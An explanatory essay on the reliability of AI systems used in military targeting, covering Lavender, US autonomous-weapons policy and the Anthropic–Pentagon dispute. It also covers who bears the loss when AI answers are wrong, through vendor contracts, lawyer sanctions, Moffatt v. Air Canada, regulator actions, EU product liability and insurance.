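In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed intelligence officers. According to his report, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about people's links to Hamas 90% of the time, and then received approval to use it widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

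The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The sample and the method of checking it are not public, so outsiders cannot confirm the 90% figure. If the figure is right and the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate would be between about 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 people marked. Being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked.

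The 90% figure also depends on the analysts who supplied the reference answers. If a militant had given his old phone to a cousin, an analyst using the same phone records as Lavender might also have mistaken the cousin for the militant. And a link to Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civilian government. Even if 90% of the people Lavender flagged had links to Hamas, a smaller share may have been lawful targets.

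### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

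The directive calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and for further testing after a system is changed, but it sets no maximum error rate. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request operator input, which is a form of abstention. Senior officials must generally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though some weapons are exempt, such as certain defensive systems that a person supervises.

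According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. Just Security argued in July that the update should tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

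The memorandum defines reliability as a system performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those it was not intended for. A proof or a test can establish reliability, but robustness is much harder because nobody can list every circumstance in a war.

Recent evidence suggests that the Pentagon's practice is less strict than its policy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not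 know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The principles, which come from a 2021 memo, aren't binding, and some projects were at an early stage.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that planners want to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the military buys in quantity. Combat is the most realistic test, but by then people have already been exposed to the errors. It can also show whether a drone reached its target without showing whether it was the right target.

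The Pentagon's rules for software are more cautious. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September, that treats AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most capable AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon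 on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei's statement that his company's product is unreliable is more believable than a claim of infallibility would be, because it risked losing the company a large customer. But he gives no error rate, test or standard that a model would have to meet, so outsiders can't check the statement or tell when it stops being true. More capable models have also appeared since he made it.

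The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026), but the Pentagon maintained that a private company should not limit military action. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The two sides were worried about different failures. If a model does not select a target because its confidence is low, this protects against killing the wrong person, but a commander under attack may see it as a breakdown.

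In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Rita Lin, a judge in California, struck down one designation in August, calling it "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, which the government opposed on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

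These rulings concern the government's powers and Anthropic's rights. They don't settle whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to select targets.

### Is human error the right comparison?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that the weapons should be compared with soldiers, who also make mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people, partly because they don't act out of fear or anger.

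In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Requiring a machine to be perfect could therefore lead to more deaths if the alternative is a frightened crew that makes more mistakes.

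Comparing machines with people is sound in principle, but it requires error rates for both on the same cases, with reliable reference answers. Engineers can obtain these for collision avoidance by running pilots and software through the same simulated encounters. No public study provides them for identifying combatants, and militaries often don't know their own soldiers' error rates.

A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it selects more targets. Analysts who select 100 targets and get 10% wrong make 10 mistakes, while a system that selects 1,000 and gets 5% wrong makes 50. A commander would have to compare the total harm, including the harm from any attacks that would not have happened without the system.

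Machines are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes as each other. A tired soldier's mistake may affect one checkpoint, but a fault in a drone's software is present in every drone that runs it, and an enemy who finds the fault can exploit all of those drones at once. An average error rate from peacetime trials would not reveal this.

Militaries may also keep a person in charge of each decision, and then what matters is the error rate of the person and machine together. The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire, but they accepted the computer's output, like the radiologists shown wrong suggestions. A fair trial would compare soldiers working alone with soldiers using the system, under realistic time pressure and against opponents trying to deceive both groups.

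## Who pays when a guaranteed answer is wrong?

When an AI system gives a wrong answer, the loss usually falls first on the person who relied on it, or on her client. Whether she can recover that loss from the seller depends mostly on the seller's contract and on how much liability the law allows the contract to exclude.

### What the contracts promise

LexisNexis once advertised hallucination-free linked citations. Under its general terms for online services, as they stood in 2025, it supplied its material "as is", without a warranty of accuracy. The terms capped its liability for most claims at the customer's actual losses or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was less. If a small law firm paid $6,000 a year and lost a $400,000 case because it relied on a false citation, it could recover at most $6,000 under the cap, and it might recover nothing because there was no warranty.

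AWS offers "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, but its standard customer agreement disclaimed any warranty that its services are free of errors and capped its liability at a year's fees for the service involved. Its terms for AI services warned that output can be inaccurate and made customers responsible for checking it and for any decisions they base on it. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

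In the promises quoted earlier, neither Pramaana Labs nor Scaled Cognition names a sum it would pay for a wrong answer. The companies may promise more in their contracts with business customers, but such contracts are usually private.

These caps have a reasonable purpose. A company that charges $500 a month can't insure every lawsuit in which a customer uses its product, especially when it doesn't know what is at stake or whether anyone will check the answer. But because the seller has not agreed to pay if the product fails, a buyer should treat the advertised guarantee as what the seller hopes the product will do.

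### Why the lawyer pays

The lawyer who quoted LexisNexis's assurance to a court argued that trusting Lexis+ AI had been reasonable because of its good reputation and the company's promise of accurate citations. The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the Bar. LLRX describes another lawyer who blamed training sessions where Eve, a legal AI company, gave assurances about its safeguards. That excuse was weaker because Eve told customers on its own website to "Trust but Verify".

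Such excuses rarely succeed, because a lawyer's duties to the client and the court don't pass to a supplier. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes the duties of competence, supervision and candour as nondelegable. It also cites the American Bar Association's advice that lawyers should understand what AI can and can't do and independently verify its output before relying on it.

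A California appeal court applied the same principle in December 2025 without deciding whether the lawyer had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the court ordered him to pay $7,500 over invented quotations and misstated cases, because whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents.

Lawyers who sign a colleague's work can be liable too. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered every lawyer in the signature blocks of two filings to explain why it should not sanction them for unchecked AI citations. One lawyer had taken responsibility for the error, which came from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), the judge fined him $5,000, two co-signers $3,000 each, and a third co-signer $1,000. A fifth lawyer avoided sanctions.

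Courts also expect lawyers to do more than check that the cases they cite exist. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers over invented cases and quotations that they had tried to pass off as typing errors. Steptoe quotes the court as saying that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", and notes that the order is a precedent for later cases. By this standard, even a tool that fully delivered what LexisNexis originally promised would leave the lawyer with most of the work. A rule change that UNC Law Library describes is less demanding, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

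The strongest reason for holding the lawyer responsible is that she can discover in minutes that a case is invented, and if she doesn't check, the judge and her opponent have to. Holding her responsible is less fair when the error is hard to find, because the seller knows far more about how often its product fails than a law firm, which can't check 3,000 answers before it subscribes. But holding the lawyer responsible to the court needn't excuse the seller, who could reimburse her for a fine if the contract allowed it.

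Sometimes the loss is much larger than these fines. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms had to pay $31,100 after one used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, and lawyers at both firms put its contents into a brief without checking them. Charlotin records that the court's special master pointed out two problems, and that the revised brief still contained six AI errors. It isn't clear which of the three tools produced the errors. LexisNexis' *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* describes a $110,000 sanction against two lawyers in Oregon for 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations. It also describes an Alabama family whose lawyer cited cases that didn't exist. The state's Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in a trust dispute, so the clients bore the loss from a mistake they had no practical way of catching.

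### When a company has to honour its chatbot's answer

A customer who asks a company's chatbot a question has no lawyer to check the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided that the airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. The website's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because, as another page of the website explained, it didn't give the reduction after travel.

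Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

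The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on negligence, so a company that took reasonable care might not have to pay for a similar mistake. But it shows why a business should read its AI supplier's contract. If a million customers each lost as much as Moffatt, the business could owe them hundreds of millions of dollars, while the supplier might owe the business only a year's fees.

### Claims without evidence

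Regulators can act before a wrong answer has harmed anyone, by challenging the advertisement.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals sent it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 and, according to Healthcare Dive, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, the same number. Both rates depend heavily on which errors count as severe or critical.

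The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and settled with the company in September 2024. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) describes the company's figures as "likely inaccurate", but doesn't give its own error rate or explain how investigators tested the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The public therefore still doesn't know how often the software made serious errors.

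Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. It paid no civil penalty, although the National Law Review notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The disclosure may help hospitals more than a fine would have, because a hospital that knows how a company defines and counts hallucinations can check a sample of notes itself.

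US companies need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it, so the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can challenge a claim about a product without showing that the product fails. DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

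The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. If DoNotPay wants to claim in an advertisement that its service can match a real lawyer, it must now have enough evidence to support the claim.

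In a second case, the FTC did have a test result. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In independent testing cited by the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than chance. The 98% figure might have been true of student essays, but Workado advertised it for all kinds of text.

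The final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) dates to 28 August 2025, requires no payment. According to the FTC, its main condition is that Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors when it makes the claim. The proposed order also required the company to publish a description of that evidence within a day. If regulators required the same disclosure from everyone who sells AI for professional work, a company that advertised "no hallucinations" after checking 75 answers would have to disclose how many it had checked.

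These cases give sellers a reason to publish better evidence, but they do little for individual buyers. DoNotPay's payment was small, and neither FTC order requires a company to pay for future wrong answers.

### The European Union's new liability rules

A contract can't exclude liability under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

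An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, so a claim that a medical system never makes mistakes could count against its maker. A warning in the small print can't by itself make an unsafe product safe.

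A patient who can't see how an AI system works will struggle to prove that it is defective. A court can therefore order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim. If a hospital's software miscalculates a drug dose and injures a patient, she can claim from the software's maker, whatever the hospital's contract says. But if an AI legal assistant gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, or an AI tax assistant's mistake costs a seller a penalty, they can't claim under the directive. In law and finance, where most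 losses are financial, who pays still depends on the contract and national law.

Courts will also have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer makes the chatbot defective. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who did so suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product, so the maker of a medical chatbot could argue that its customer received only information. The customer could reply that the software's function is to give advice, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink only carried it. Her argument seems stronger when the software calculates a dose from her own data than when it repeats general advice.

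The new law is a directive, so it takes effect through national legislation, which member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The 1985 directive still governs products that were already on the market, unless they are later changed so substantially that they count as new products.

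### What insurers cover

A lawyer's or doctor's professional liability insurance may pay for a mistake that began with an AI system, since many policies were written without such mistakes in mind. Some insurers have tried to limit this exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available to US insurers. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability, which would rule out claims arising from any use of AI. A firm that relies on an AI tool should therefore check its own policy as well as the seller's contract.

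Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses from AI failures, including hallucinations. One wrong answer isn't enough to trigger a payment, because the policy treats the error rate found when Armilla assessed the system as normal. It could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell to 85% after Armilla had assessed it at 95%.

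An insurer needs an estimate of how often it will have to pay. In a simple case,

expected cost = answers × error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average payment

Suppose a company gives a million answers a year, and its insurer expects to pay $100,000 in claims, averaging $5,000 each. The insurer therefore expects 20 claims, or one for every 50,000 answers. If only one error in ten leads to a claim, the insurer is assuming an error rate of one in 5,000. The premium would be higher than $100,000, to cover the insurer's costs and profit and the risk that one fault produces many claims at once.

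A company that advertises its insurance as proof that its system can't be wrong has misunderstood what the insurer agreed to. An insurer can profitably cover a system that makes frequent errors if the premium is high enough. The policy does show that someone outside the company has put money on an estimate of the risk, and a buyer can ask to see the assessment behind it.

### Guarantees with money behind them

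Some software companies pay for wrong answers. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, promises to pay any penalty and interest that a customer owes because of an error in TurboTax's calculations, but not if the customer enters the wrong income. The guarantee covers only arithmetic and written rules, the part of a tax return that a company can test most thoroughly.

Several large AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, also promise to defend business customers against claims that their systems' output infringes copyright. This protects a customer if her AI-written report copies someone's work, but not if the report is wrong.

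A seller whose errors were very rare could afford to promise more. If one answer in a million caused a loss, paying $10,000 per loss would cost an average of one cent per answer. At one in a thousand, the average would be $10. A seller might refuse even at the lower rate, because a single fault could affect thousands of customers on the same day, or because customers with a guarantee might stop checking the answers. It could limit both risks by capping its total payout and requiring customers to open each cited source. The contract would also have to define a wrong answer and name someone other than the seller to apply that definition.
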